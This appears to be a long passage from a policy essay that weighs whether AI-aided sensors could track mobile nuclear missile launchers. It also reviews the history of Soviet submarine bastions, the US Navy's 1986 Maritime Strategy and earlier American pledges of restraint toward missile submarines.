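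North Korea relies more on tunnels. CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimates that a base at Sinpung-dong, 27 kilometres from the Chinese border, holds six to nine mobile intercontinental missiles with their launchers, though Pimpale counts only Russia and China as owners of such missiles. The base is one of about 15 to 20 missile facilities that North Korea has never declared. In a study of another base, Sakkanmol, CSIS describes the usual layout: a narrow, dead-end mountain valley with underground shelters for launchers, missiles, warheads and support vehicles. In a war, according to Live Science's *Satellite Images Reveal North Korea's Missile Program Is Very Much Alive*, each launcher would drive to a site chosen in advance, often a flat clearing beside the road, fire, and then move to a second site to fire again.

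A launcher on patrol also needs guards, fuel and contact with its headquarters, all of which make it easier to find. A convoy of military vehicles is rarer than a single heavy truck, and its radio signals may reveal its position even when trees hide it.

### What each sensor can do

Imaging radar, known as synthetic aperture radar, combines echoes from many points along a satellite's path into a detailed picture. It works at night and through cloud. Most radar satellites once could not image moving objects, but Pimpale says even commercial ones can now image a moving truck. Moving-target radar instead shows every vehicle above a certain speed over a wide area, but a vehicle that stops disappears from the display.

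RAND's *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* proposes surveying traffic with moving-target radar on a high-altitude drone, using software to discard vehicles that do not look military, and examining the rest more closely with imaging radar. The United States plans to put moving-target radar on satellites, with the first launches in 2028 according to Pimpale. The satellites would replace the E-8 JSTARS, an aircraft whose radar could tell tanks from trucks. Pimpale thinks they will almost certainly be able to do the same. That is plausible, but the E-8's ability does not guarantee it, because a satellite is much further from the road than an aircraft.

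Radar satellites look sideways, so mountains cast radar shadows where a launcher can hide. Optical satellites can look straight down into a valley, but they need daylight and clear sky. An attacker who can choose the day of the attack can wait for good weather. Some satellites also record many wavelengths of light. Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017) says they can reveal a truck in a forest because metal and paint reflect light differently from leaves.

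Drones can watch a road continuously, but Russian and Chinese air defences could shoot most of them down, and the drones' arrival would warn the launcher crews. Drones are more useful against a small country, since some can watch from outside its airspace. Ground sensors disguised as rocks could detect the sound of heavy engines or vibrations in the road. Pimpale expects that a patrol that found one sensor would sweep the whole route and find the others. An attacker could also intercept radio messages or collect footage from civilian dashcams, though dashcams would help only where launchers share roads with ordinary traffic.

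Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more data on launchers than its analysts can examine. AI can search every image, compare it with earlier ones and pass on the few that matter. It can also predict where to look next. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) compares this to how Uber and FedEx move cars and aircraft to places where they expect demand. A military could likewise send its sensors where it expects launchers.

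### How fast a sighting goes out of date

Suppose 24 minutes pass between one satellite and the next. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 16 kilometres in that time. If roads run in every direction, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 800 square kilometres.

The crew can also plan around the gap if they know when the satellites pass. With shelters every 16 kilometres, they could drive from one to the next before the next satellite passed. If the gap shrank to five minutes, they would need a shelter about every 3.3 kilometres, or some 300 along a 1,000-kilometre route instead of about 60. Pimpale says radar satellites now pass over a given region roughly every half hour. An attacker could add cheap dummy satellites that record nothing but would still force crews to take cover more often.

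Even if the gap were closed completely, the launcher could still move while the weapon was in flight. Daryl Press, writing for NIDS in 2023, notes that American nuclear missiles generally do not rely on outside signals in flight, because an enemy could jam them or use them to break into the missile's systems. A satellite might therefore track the launcher as it drove away from the target point but have no way to send the missile its new position.

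The table shows how many warheads an attacker would need for one launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour, assuming each warhead disables any launcher within 3 kilometres. The figures for a dense road network are minimums, because the areas the warheads destroy would have to overlap.

| Satellite coverage | Missile flight time | Launcher could be up to | One road | Dense road network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
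| Continuous | 10 minutes | 6.7 km away | 3 warheads | 5 warheads |
| Continuous | 30 minutes | 20 km away | 7 | 45 |
| 24-minute gap | 10 minutes | 22.7 km away | 8 | 58 |
| 24-minute gap | 30 minutes | 36 km away | 12 | 144 |

A land-based missile takes roughly thirty minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and a mobile launcher can move in that time. Destroying 100 launchers would take 500 warheads at five per launcher, but 4,500 at 45 per launcher, which is more than twice what the United States has deployed. So an attacker who could track launchers continuously would also need to fire from close by or use a weapon that could change course after launch. Terrain matters just as much, since a launcher that can use only one mountain road is far easier to hit than one with a whole road network.

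### Too many false alarms

Suppose that 100 launchers are hidden among 100,000 vehicles, and that image-recognition software classifies both launchers and other vehicles correctly 99% of the time. It would flag 99 launchers, but also about 1,000 of the other 99,900 vehicles. Only about one in 11 flagged vehicles would be a launcher, because ordinary vehicles are so much more common.

A second look would eliminate most of the false alarms if its errors were independent of the first look's. Of the roughly 1,100 flagged vehicles, the software would flag about 98 launchers and ten other vehicles again. A third look would leave about 97 launchers and probably no false alarms. But the software would have missed about three launchers, and each could be carrying a missile with several warheads.

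In practice the errors would not be independent. A crane or tank transporter that looks like a launcher in one image will probably look like one in the next. If the software mistook the same 100 vehicles for launchers every time, the attacker's final list would contain 97 launchers and 100 other vehicles. The attacker also has to match each vehicle in the second image to the same one in the first, which is hard on a busy road when the images are 24 minutes apart.

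Data fusion helps here because different sensors tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a receiver picks up military radio traffic near 90% of the launchers but only 5% of the lookalikes. An attacker who kept only the vehicles with radio traffic nearby would have about 87 launchers and five lookalikes. This would remove most of the lookalikes from the list, but it would also lose ten more launchers.

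Watching the garrisons may help even more. If satellites detected the launchers leaving and tracked the traffic nearby, the software might have to search only 2,000 vehicles instead of 100,000. At the same 99% accuracy, it would initially produce 19 false alarms instead of 1,000. The search could therefore depend largely on the first few minutes after the launchers left. A crew that drove out under cloud, or straight into a tunnel, could force the software to search all 100,000 vehicles again.

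Decoys make this worse because more looks do not remove them. If the owner added 400 dummies that the software flagged as readily as real launchers, about 388 would still be on the target list after three looks, along with 97 launchers. At five warheads for each of these 485 targets, the attacker would need over 2,400. If another sensor could expose nine dummies in ten, the attacker would have about 136 targets and need 680 warheads. Repeated observation may soon expose a dummy that sits still in a field. Pimpale points out that a dummy that behaves exactly like a launcher needs a vehicle and a crew, so large numbers would strain the owner too.

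The owner can also attack the software. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warned in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that specially designed false data could make a neural network misidentify an object with high confidence, and that an opponent could corrupt the training data. They knew of no complete solution. Press replies to such objections that early algorithms were easy to fool, but that machine learning is good at finding faint patterns in noise and will improve with more data. Both may be right, since a trick that works on today's software may fail after the next update. The owner cannot test its camouflage on the enemy's actual system, so it has no safe way to find out whether the trick still works.

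### The Scud hunt of 1991

The best-known wartime attempt to find mobile launchers failed. In the Gulf War, Iraq fired about 88 modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, according to the Atlantic Council. Allied aircraft flew some 2,400 sorties over suspected launch sites in western Iraq, about 27 for every missile fired, with minimal success. Breaking Defense says Saddam Hussein hoped the attacks on Israel would draw it into the war and break up the Arab coalition against him. The allies therefore had strong political reasons to keep looking for the launchers, even when the missiles did little damage.

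The pilots were watching for the plume of a launch so that they could destroy the truck before it got away, which might stop a second missile but not the first. A disarming strike would require finding the launchers before any of them fired, which is harder than what the allies failed to do. The allies also had advantages that they would not have in Russia or China, since their aircraft could patrol the launch areas and western Iraq is mostly open desert.

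But the sensors of 1991 are a poor guide to today's, as the Belfer Center brief on Lieber and Press's research notes. A modern force would not have to wait for a missile's exhaust plume to find its launcher.

Results from recent wars need the same caution. An air force that has beaten its enemy's air defences can keep drones over the launch areas for days and destroy launch trucks as they come out. It may report destroying a high percentage of launchers, but many may have fired first, some may have been dummies, and the original number may be unknown. A fair test of AI would also need to separate its effect from the effects of the drones and control of the air. The war in Ukraine offers better evidence about hiding. Pimpale notes that mesh tunnels have been built over roads there to stop drones, and thinks a country could build many similar ones against radar.

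### Lieber and Press's model of North Korea

Lieber and Press, who think new technology is making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy, tested the idea on North Korea's road network. Their model, which Ludvik (2017) describes in *Article Review 88* as a geospatial analysis, used maps to work out how much of the network remote sensors could cover. Lieber and Press concluded that North Korea's launchers were highly vulnerable to detection and then destruction.

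Ludvik finds the analysis impressive but thinks it may give readers an exaggerated picture. Lieber and Press say in a footnote that their results do not apply directly to much bigger countries such as Russia and China. A bigger country has more road to cover, and its launchers can move further from the coasts and borders where drones can safely fly.

Surveillance can also cover a road without identifying what is on it. Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on North Korea's missiles, asked in Inside Science whether the United States could combine so much data reliably and get it to the right people in time to act. He expected North Korea to find countermeasures to whatever the Americans built.

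One countermeasure is to hide launchers in tunnels, which a map of roads can miss. A launcher that leaves its tunnel and drives 5 kilometres to a clearing at 40 kilometres an hour is on the road for seven and a half minutes. If a satellite passes every 24 minutes and the crew doesn't plan around it, the chance of a pass during the drive is about 31%. If nine launchers left at unrelated times, the chance of catching all nine on the road would be about one in 35,000. A drone watching continuously could catch every one, but the attacker would have to identify and destroy each launcher within those few minutes plus the time its crew needs to prepare the missile.

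Critics also objected to the wider argument about sensors. In an exchange of letters that the physicist Alvin Saperstein opened in 2018, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that Lieber and Press had listed only trends that help the seeker, and that jamming, anti-satellite weapons and hiding tactics would improve too. Lieber and Press agreed that countermeasures could work, but said that launcher crews now have a much harder job than they did a few decades ago, when an enemy could hardly monitor a large area deep inside another country. They added that states keep many mobile missiles in hardened shelters, which accurate weapons can now destroy.

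The criticism is fair, but so is much of the reply. The model is most convincing for North Korea, because the country is small and its enemies can fly close to it. Even so, showing how much of the road network sensors can cover does not prove that an attacker would destroy every missile, and one missed launcher could still destroy a city.

### Tracking launchers in Russia and China

Research on larger countries has mostly focused on radar satellites. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007) examined whether a radar network that the United States was then proposing could follow China's DF-31. Li doubted that it could do so persistently if China took steps to hide the missiles. But he did not call the missiles safe, because the United States had such a large arsenal that it might destroy some launchers without knowing exactly where they were.

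Part of the later disagreement came from vagueness about what tracking involves. A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* criticizes the debate for lacking any framework for how an attacker estimates a launcher's position and how that estimate changes as information ages.

*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis, builds such a framework. It simulates groups of radar satellites many times with random variations to see how often they detect launchers, then models how the attacker's uncertainty about the launchers' positions grows between detections. Finally, it calculates whether the attacker has enough warheads to cover the possible positions with nuclear explosions, as in the table above. MacDonald found that tracking would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. He also found that cheap countermeasures,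 some already available, would defeat the system, so he thought it unlikely to undermine mobile missiles.

The two most recent technical treatments both draw on MacDonald's 2025 article, *Tracking mobile missiles*, but reach different conclusions. Lalwani cites it for the many ways to hide launchers, from netting and decoys to shooting at satellites in a crisis. Pimpale thinks the chances of finding them are much better. He says the United States or China could build a network today that continuously tracked trucks across a whole country, without needing a lead in AI.

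Cost explains some of the difference. If 50 satellites cost $300 billion, each costs $6 billion. Pimpale thinks AI could reduce unit costs by orders of magnitude, and even a tenfold reduction would bring the total down to $30 billion, which either government could afford. But cheaper satellites would be no better at detecting launchers under a roof, so lower costs wouldn't weaken MacDonald's argument about countermeasures.

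Pimpale accepts that defenders could respond within months and describes what might follow. A metal mesh over the road blocks radar much as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves, but optical satellites can see through it, so the defender adds a layer of cloth. The attacker could then find the truck by using lasers tuned to the gases in engine exhaust, which would leak through the cloth. Detecting a single truck's exhaust from orbit would first require more powerful lasers and more sensitive instruments. The defender could turn off the engine, switch to electric power, or seal the covered road and filter the air inside, at rising cost.

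Hiding the launcher inside a short tunnel may not be enough. Pimpale suggests a few hundred miles of covered road on remote government land. If the roads totalled 480 kilometres and one warhead disabled everything along 6 kilometres, 80 warheads could destroy the whole system without the attacker knowing where the launchers were. A hundred launchers would be better protected in separate silos. To make an attacker use 1,000 warheads, the covered roads would have to stretch 6,000 kilometres. Pimpale compares the likely result to the shelters that the United States considered for its MX missile but abandoned as too expensive.

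Instead of covering every road, the defender could combine some tunnels with forests, dummies and jammers, so that the attacker could not rely on any one method. Jammers can fill a radar's frequencies with noise or create false echoes, but their signals reveal their positions, so the defender would need decoy jammers as well. Anti-satellite weapons could create gaps in satellite coverage, but Lalwani thinks states would hesitate to use them in peacetime because that would be so provocative.

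Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, also find that new technologies could help states either find launchers or hide them. They think a combination of these technologies could allow states to watch, identify and track launchers persistently, which would weaken deterrence and encourage an arms race. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reported that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles, and warned of more dangerous crises and larger arsenals as a result.

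A state hiding mobile launchers probably has the advantage in a crisis that lasts for weeks, provided it has already built dummies and shelters. Its position looks worse if it first learns of a new tracking system when the crisis starts. New satellites take at least a year or two to deploy, which gives the state time to react, but better software could arrive without warning.

### Launchers or submarines first?

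Mobile launchers will probably be exposed before submarines, because the sensors for finding launchers already exist and work over long distances. AI only has to make better use of the data they collect. Finding submarines would still require either a new sensor that can detect a quiet boat from far away or tens of thousands of existing sensors in the water.

Mobile launchers may not stay exposed for as long as submarines, however. Covering roads and building dummy launchers takes months, while replacing submarines that turned out to be too noisy might take years. An attacker that suddenly became able to find launchers would therefore have little time to use the advantage, and its rival would also have a reason to act quickly.

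Missing one launcher is also less dangerous for the attacker than missing one submarine, because a launcher carries a single missile, while an American submarine carries about 90 warheads. Pimpale adds that interceptors able to hit missiles just after launch would work better against missiles from launchers, because a submarine can fire many in quick succession. A government interested in damage limitation could therefore gain from finding most of a rival's launchers, even if it could not find them all.

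North Korea has the most to fear from AI tracking of mobile launchers because its territory is small, it has no dependable force at sea, and its enemies have excellent sensors. China comes next, since it has far more warheads on mobile launchers than on submarines, though its new silos have made it less dependent on the launchers. Russia has less to fear because it has more land, more forest and a larger submarine force. The United States, Britain and France have no mobile launchers, so a promise not to hunt them would protect only other countries' weapons.

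The searches for submarines and mobile launchers also affect each other. Pimpale expects that if a state came to believe its submarines were exposed, it might keep its launchers on patrol all the time instead of leaving them in garrison. The launchers would be harder to destroy in a surprise attack, but more nuclear missiles would be on the roads every day, and a rival would have more reason to build satellites to follow them.

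## How Soviet, Russian and Chinese submarines came to hide in defended waters

The best evidence on how a state behaves when a rival can find its submarines comes from the Soviet Union. From the 1970s, Moscow kept most of its newer missile submarines in defended waters near home and assigned much of its fleet to guard them. In the 1980s, the US Navy announced that it would attack them there in a war. The two navies never fought, so this history shows how Moscow prepared for such attacks but not how it would have reacted to losing submarines.

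### Past the listening barriers

Early Soviet missile submarines had to come close to the American coast to fire at American cities, a problem Stefanick described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Attacking the Soviet Sea Based Deterrent* (1986). That year, 20 of the 62 Soviet missile submarines still belonged to the Yankee class, whose missiles could not reach the United States from Soviet waters.

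A Yankee-class submarine leaving the bases on the Kola Peninsula, in the Arctic, travelled more than 1,500 miles past Norway and then had to go between Greenland and Iceland or between Iceland and Britain. The gap between Greenland and Iceland is less than 200 miles wide, and the one between Iceland and Scotland is about twice that. NATO could watch both with seabed hydrophones, patrol aircraft and attack submarines. In the Pacific, the exits from the Sea of Japan were narrower still and much closer to the Soviet bases. Submarines leaving Petropavlovsk, on the Kamchatka Peninsula, did not have to go through any such gap.

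Soviet submarines were also noisier than the submarines hunting them. From 1974 to 1989, the political scientist Bradford Dismukes directed a group at the Center for Naval Analyses that advised the US Navy's planners. In *The Return of Great-Power Competition* (2020), he writes that Moscow knew about this disadvantage from daily operations and from its spies.

Statements by American officials also gave Moscow reason to worry about its missile submarines. Perse (1986), in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, collected those made from 1970 to 1985. Until 1965, the United States had said that in a war it would sink Soviet missile submarines to limit the damage to its own territory. It then officially gave up damage limitation, but its officials kept listing missile submarines among the threats the Navy had to counter. They also said that American forces could not tell missile submarines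 from attack submarines. Perse concludes that Moscow had strong reasons to expect an attack on its missile submarines, and that a few American denials around 1980 probably did little to change its mind.

### Missiles that could reach America from home

With the SS-N-8 missile, Soviet submarines no longer needed to cross the barriers. Tritten dates the missile's first deployment to 1972, and the Delta I submarine that carried it entered service in 1973. From the Barents Sea, north of the Kola Peninsula, a Delta could hit North America without passing any NATO hydrophones in the Atlantic. In the Pacific, Deltas could use the Sea of Okhotsk, which Soviet lawyers had claimed as a "closed sea".

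Dismukes thinks it nearly certain that these bastions were in operation by 1973. Sergey Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, described the new arrangement in eleven articles that the navy's journal published in 1972 and 1973. As Dismukes reads them, the submarines would hold back their missiles when a nuclear war began, and Soviet leaders would threaten to fire them to deter further attacks and dictate the terms of peace.

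In 1988, Tritten found the evidence for a nuclear reserve at sea "extremely thin" and doubted that Soviet generals would entrust it to the navy, the lowest-ranked of their five services. But Dismukes says that nothing that has emerged since the Soviet collapse contradicts the idea of such a reserve. Both agree that most of the newer submarines stayed near home.

Guarding the missile submarines became the main task of the rest of the Soviet fleet. Senior American intelligence officers quoted by Perse expected the navy to defend them in layers, using aircraft and its newest surface ships and attack submarines. It also had about 150 diesel-electric submarines, which were of little use for chasing ships across an ocean but very quiet when lying in wait near home. Defending the missile submarines was expensive. Stefanick's report for the Federation of American Scientists estimated that the Soviet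 Union had invested about six times as much in each warhead at sea as in each one on a land-based missile or bomber.

The American hunt for Soviet submarines was not the only reason for the bastions. Tritten thought that keeping nuclear weapons close to home suited a government that wanted tight control over them, and longer-range missiles would have allowed that even if American submarines had been unable to hear Soviet ones. But a wish for control does not explain why so many ships had to stand guard. The obvious explanation is the threat from American submarines.

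The US Navy took years to accept that Soviet missile submarines were hiding in defended waters. Analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses used Soviet officers' published writings to describe these bastions in the early 1970s, but naval intelligence ignored their work. It kept expecting Soviet submarines to pour into the Atlantic on the first day of a war to sink supply ships, as German ones had. The first national intelligence estimate devoted to the Soviet navy, in 1974, did not mention the possibility that the fleet would protect missile submarines. According to Dismukes, a secret source confirmed the analysts' account in every detail in 1980 or 1981, and the admiral in charge of the US Navy still expressed disbelief when his staff briefed him.

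So, according to Dismukes, the Soviet fleet spent seven or eight years guarding against a campaign that American planners had not yet designed. The Soviets were reacting to American submarines' capabilities and to hints about how they might be used. Americans believed for even longer, from the late 1940s to the mid-1980s, that the Soviet navy would attack Atlantic shipping, and Dismukes has found no single satisfactory explanation for this belief. Huckabey (2018), in a doctoral thesis, finds that the Americans who saw the Soviet navy as defensive and those who saw it as offensive could both claim in the end to have been right.

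### The Maritime Strategy of 1986

Once the US Navy accepted that the bastions existed, it began planning to break into them. The U.S. Naval Institute's *No Bastions for the Bear* (1985) recalls a prize-winning 1984 essay by David Rivkin that called for a fleet of 600 ships and 15 carrier groups to support an offensive strategy. Admiral James Watkins, then the head of the Navy, published an offensive strategy in January 1986.

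*U.S. Naval Strategy in the 1980s* (Hattendorf and Swartz, 2008) reprints Watkins's text. In a crisis, before any fighting, attack submarines and patrol aircraft would move towards Soviet waters. If war broke out, they would use conventional weapons to wage "an aggressive campaign against all Soviet submarines, including ballistic missile submarines" until the war ended on American terms.

Watkins gave two reasons. One was to keep Soviet attack submarines busy at home, away from the ships carrying troops and supplies to Europe. The other was to shift the nuclear balance. Every missile submarine the Navy sank would leave Moscow with fewer warheads, while American ships carrying cruise missiles gathered around the Soviet coast. Using nuclear weapons would look worse to Soviet leaders each day, and continuing the conventional war would risk it turning nuclear at any time, so Watkins expected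 them to settle.

Mike McDevitt, a retired rear admiral who helped put the strategy into practice, calls it "strategically dangerous" in the Center for International Maritime Security's *Mike McDevitt on the Strategic Studies Group and Connecting Strategy with Programming*. He says the strategy aimed to eliminate or greatly reduce the Soviet nuclear reserve.

Sinking Soviet submarines would have shifted the balance less than this suggests. In 1986 the Soviet Union kept only about a quarter of its long-range warheads on submarines, so about three quarters would have remained even if the US Navy had sunk every one. In the Federation of American Scientists report, Stefanick thought it unlikely that losing some submarines would make Soviet leaders stop a war they were winning on land.

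He also doubted that the Navy could sink them quickly. He imagined 20 American submarines searching the shallow part of the Arctic, about 2.7 million square kilometres, at 20 knots. They would need nine weeks for a 95% chance of detecting their targets if each could detect a Soviet boat 2 nautical miles away, and about two days if each could detect one 50 nautical miles away. His best guess was a month. Submarines usually search at less than 10 knots, which would at least double the time if their detection range did not increase.

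None of these figures accounts for Soviet defences. Soviet crews could have surrounded decoys with mines, and if an American submarine sank under the ice, the US Navy might not have known for days. The Soviet navy could have sent well over half its missile submarines to sea within a few days, but American submarines from the east coast needed at least five days to arrive. The US Navy therefore had a strong reason to send its submarines before a war started, while they could still follow Soviet boats out of port.

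### Would sinking them have started a nuclear war?

Barry Posen, a political scientist now at MIT, had raised the danger before the strategy was public. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), he warned that a large conventional war could push leaders towards decisions they neither intended nor wanted to make. Writers on nuclear strategy call this inadvertent escalation.

He applied the idea to the bastions in a later interview with Filipoff, *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*. NATO's policy was to keep a war conventional for as long as possible, but sinking a missile submarine with a conventional torpedo destroys its nuclear weapons just as a nuclear torpedo would. The conventional fighting would have looked to Moscow like "the first phase of a counterforce nuclear attack", meaning an attack on the other side's nuclear weapons. Posen feared that Soviet leaders might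 then have used a few nuclear weapons as a warning to back off.

In the Federation of American Scientists report, Stefanick described a more specific path to nuclear war. A Soviet sensor might detect an American submarine in shallow Arctic water, where echoes could cause an ordinary torpedo to lose its target. A nuclear depth charge would not need to be accurate, and Soviet commanders might consider one explosion under the sea, far from any city, a small step. The American president would then have to choose between accepting it and widening the nuclear war. Stefanick thought Soviet leaders were unlikely to fire at the United States itself, because that would invite retaliation against their own country, but he was less sure that a submarine captain who was about to die would hold back.

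Watkins had answers to some of this. He thought fighting at sea was unlikely to cause escalation by itself, because the Soviet Union was mainly a land power. He also argued that using nuclear weapons would not help Moscow, because it would have fewer in reserve and the United States would be better placed to retaliate. He admitted that nobody could rule out escalation, but said both sides ran the risk and that this was "the nature of deterrence".

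The first answer contradicts the purpose of the plan, as Stefanick pointed out. If Soviet leaders cared enough about their submarines to end a war over them, they might also use nuclear weapons to save them, and if they cared too little to escalate, losing submarines would not make them surrender. The strategy could work only if the losses hurt enough to force a settlement but not enough to provoke escalation. Watkins's second answer has a similar weakness, because if Moscow's position was going to get worse every day, its best time to escalate was early.

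The strongest evidence for the Navy's position comes from Soviet plans. Tritten noted that Soviet officers openly intended to sink Western missile submarines during a conventional war, for much the same reasons as Watkins, and had published nothing suggesting they expected a nuclear response. Perhaps they saw such losses as an ordinary part of war. But their confidence that the West would tolerate these losses is weak evidence of how the Soviet government would have reacted to losing its own submarines.

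Posen preferred to keep the barriers in the Atlantic and hold the attack submarines in reserve. He argued that the Soviet navy would still have had to guard its bastions, because American submarines could enter them at any time. He most feared a rush of submarines into the Barents Sea during a crisis, which might have caused "an entirely unnecessary war".

A president might also have struggled to stop that rush once it began. Stefanick estimated that as many as 20 to 30 American submarines could have been in Soviet home waters, where contacting them by radio might have given them away. Moscow's uncertainty about where the submarines were made them an effective threat, but it also meant that Moscow could not have confirmed they had left if the president had ordered them out as a concession.

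### Russian and Chinese bastions today

Stefanick places Russia's patrols today in the Barents and Kara Seas, the Sea of Okhotsk and nearby waters off Kamchatka. Chinese missile submarines probably use the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea, and perhaps parts of the East China Sea and the very shallow Bohai Gulf. Like the Soviet navy before them, both navies keep their missile submarines close to home because American attack submarines might detect them as they leave port. Near the coast, both countries can protect their submarines with mines, fixed sensors and land-based air defences as well as ships.

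Horowitz (2026) says in *China's Undersea Strategy* that the Chinese navy's internal documents describe its crewed submarines as highly vulnerable to American undersea surveillance. But guarding them ties up warships that the navy also wants to use far from home. Stefanick expects Chinese leaders to look for cheaper protection, such as drones and seabed sensors, to free up those warships.

American officials have said little in public about attacking these submarines, but they have not ruled it out. In 2018, Admiral Harry Harris, who led American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that China's armed missile submarines would be a capability that "must be countered". That could mean sinking them, shooting down their missiles or both. Dismukes wrote in 2020 that the Navy had recently let it be known that it was considering using submarines to "deny the bastions" to Russia. The main American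 strategy documents today, unlike those of the 1980s, do not call for attacks on missile submarines, though Stefanick thinks this could change during a long war.

The United States also has fewer submarines to send. It had 96 attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022, divided about evenly between the Atlantic and the Pacific. If 80% could go to sea in a crisis, as Stefanick assumed in 1986, the Navy would have about 20 in each ocean for all its missions. Under the Maritime Strategy, it might have used that many in Soviet waters alone.

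Dismukes opposes any return to strategic anti-submarine warfare against Russia, and says it is a rare mission in which "failure would be far better than success". He thinks Russia would almost certainly fire nuclear anti-submarine weapons if the hunt were succeeding. The United States has no such weapons to respond with at sea, and would have no reason to respond on land. Sinking nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed submarines might also cause catastrophic environmental damage. Above all, he sees no objective worth the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States.

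Dismukes's first point is a prediction, and "almost certainly" is too strong for something no navy has ever tried. His third point is harder to answer. In the 1980s the Navy could at least say it was trying to stop a Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. Someone who expects a war between Russia and NATO might make a similar argument now, but Dismukes has not changed his mind since Russia invaded Ukraine. Stefanick cites Dismukes's June 2022 post, "Strategic ASW in 2022 – A Stunningly Bad Idea".

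Dismukes would instead put pressure on Russia by blockading its trade, since its gas and grain exports depend on the sea. He wants Washington to make its declaratory policy on missile submarines, its talks with other militaries and its naval operations less threatening. He thinks statements alone would not be enough. The Navy still practises firing torpedoes under the Arctic ice, where the only possible targets are Russian submarines, and he expects Russian planners to give those exercises more weight than any statement.

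### Whose lesson does the record support?

The Soviet fleet was certainly tied down. Supporters of hunting credit hunting for this, but the Maritime Strategy had little to do with it. Watkins wrote that an American advance would force Soviet submarines to retreat into their bastions, but Dismukes points out that they had already been operating there for more than a dozen years. The benefit to Western shipping is also uncertain, because Soviet submarines had never trained to attack defended convoys and many had room for only a few torpedoes.

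If American submarines tie down a rival's fleet just by existing, Washington could promise not to hunt missile submarines and lose very little. But the rival would go on guarding its missile submarines, so the promise would not reassure it much. Dismukes reached a similar conclusion in a June 1986 memo that accompanied Perse's study, writing that there was little reason to expect large changes in Soviet plans, whatever the United States said about hunting missile submarines. Watkins's announcement caught Soviet propagandists unprepared, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Soviet View* (1987), but Dismukes was almost certain that it had not surprised the Soviet military.

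Some officials go further and credit the strategy with helping to end the Cold War. John Lehman, Navy secretary at the time, gives the Navy a major role in winning it. The evidence for this is thin. Posen told Filipoff that he knew of no thorough study of Soviet archives that would show whether the threat had deterred anyone.

Supporters of restraint can argue that the hunt cost a great deal without removing the danger. As far as anyone can judge from peacetime, the Soviet Union kept its second-strike capability. It also made its submarines much quieter and, by 1986, was spreading its nuclear reserve to mobile launchers and cruise missiles, which gave the hunters more kinds of weapon to find. But neither Dismukes nor Stefanick reports that Moscow gave submarine captains authority to fire, or planned to launch earlier, because of the hunt. At least in peacetime, its response was mostly cautious,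 as Brooks expected.

The bastions made it more likely that a conventional war would reach nuclear forces. They put missile submarines, the attack submarines guarding them and major naval bases in the same few seas. They also gave an enemy a much smaller area to search than the tens of millions of square kilometres open to American missile submarines. An American captain who entered the Barents Sea to sink attack submarines could easily have met a missile submarine, and by 1986 would have had orders to sink it too. A war over Taiwan would create a similar risk near China's patrol areas, even if nobody in Washington wanted to threaten China's deterrent.

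Nobody knows whether such a meeting would have led to nuclear use because, as Posen put it, "we never ran the experiment". The Soviet Union's caution in peacetime is also a poor guide to how every state would behave. It had three quarters of its long-range warheads on land and in bombers, and a large fleet to protect the rest. Britain has only one boat at sea, so it would have far less reason to wait calmly if it thought somebody had found that boat.

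## Earlier attempts at restraint, from sanctuaries to a US declaration

The closest precedent for a pledge not to hunt missile submarines is one sentence in a report to the US Congress. The Carter administration wrote it for fiscal 1980 and weakened it a year later, and the Reagan administration had dropped it by fiscal 1983. Others proposed agreements to keep anti-submarine forces out of certain seas or to ban certain kinds of sonar, but no government adopted one. The main obstacle was that the United States was not worried about its own submarines, so it saw little reason to protect those of other countries.

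### The sentence in the impact statement

An arms control impact statement was an administration's report to Congress on how its weapons programmes might affect arms control. Perse's 1986 review for the Center for Naval Analyses shows how quickly the wording of these statements changed.

| Fiscal year | Administration | What it told Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Carter | The US "has a declaratory policy of not developing an anti-SSBN capability" |
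| 1981 | Carter | US policy "forswears a disarming first strike" on Soviet nuclear forces, including missile submarines, and American leaders might in any case doubt that such a hunt would work well |
| 1982 | Reagan | The same promise, with part of the sentence about doubts deleted |
| 1983 | Reagan | No denial |

The 1981 text gave up most of the earlier promise, although Perse describes it as the same position with a qualifier. A promise not to develop an anti-SSBN capability rules out buying equipment for that purpose, whereas a navy that has only forsworn a disarming first strike can buy whatever it likes and can still sink missile submarines one at a time during a conventional war. The Maritime Strategy of 1986 called for sinking them in this way, which did not strictly contradict the 1981 wording. Carter's own officials made the largest cut to the promise, so a change of president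 does not explain the retreat.

The same reports also undercut the promise. In the 1980 statement, the administration said that American forces would use the same procedures to detect and locate Soviet missile submarines as for other submarines. In the 1981 statement, it conceded that long-term improvements in American anti-submarine warfare might reduce Soviet confidence in the safety of the missile submarines.

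### What a Soviet reader would have seen

Perse read congressional hearings on defence budgets, Congressional Budget Office reports, the impact statements and the defence secretaries' annual reports from 1970 to 1985. He picked out official statements consistent with a plan to attack Soviet missile submarines, then asked what an analyst in Moscow would have concluded from them.

Several came from senior officials at about the time of the denials. In 1979 Admiral Thomas Hayward, the Navy's top officer, said the Soviets had to understand that "in war there will be no sanctuaries for their forces". In 1980 William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, said the United States had developed technologies that, if enough were deployed, could put part of the Soviet submarine missile force at risk. In March 1982 Navy Secretary John Lehman told Congress that destroying missile submarines, even in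 port, could help end a nuclear war. Later that year, the computer company Control Data advertised its sonar processing in defence magazines with pictures of five Soviet submarines, four of which carried ballistic missiles.

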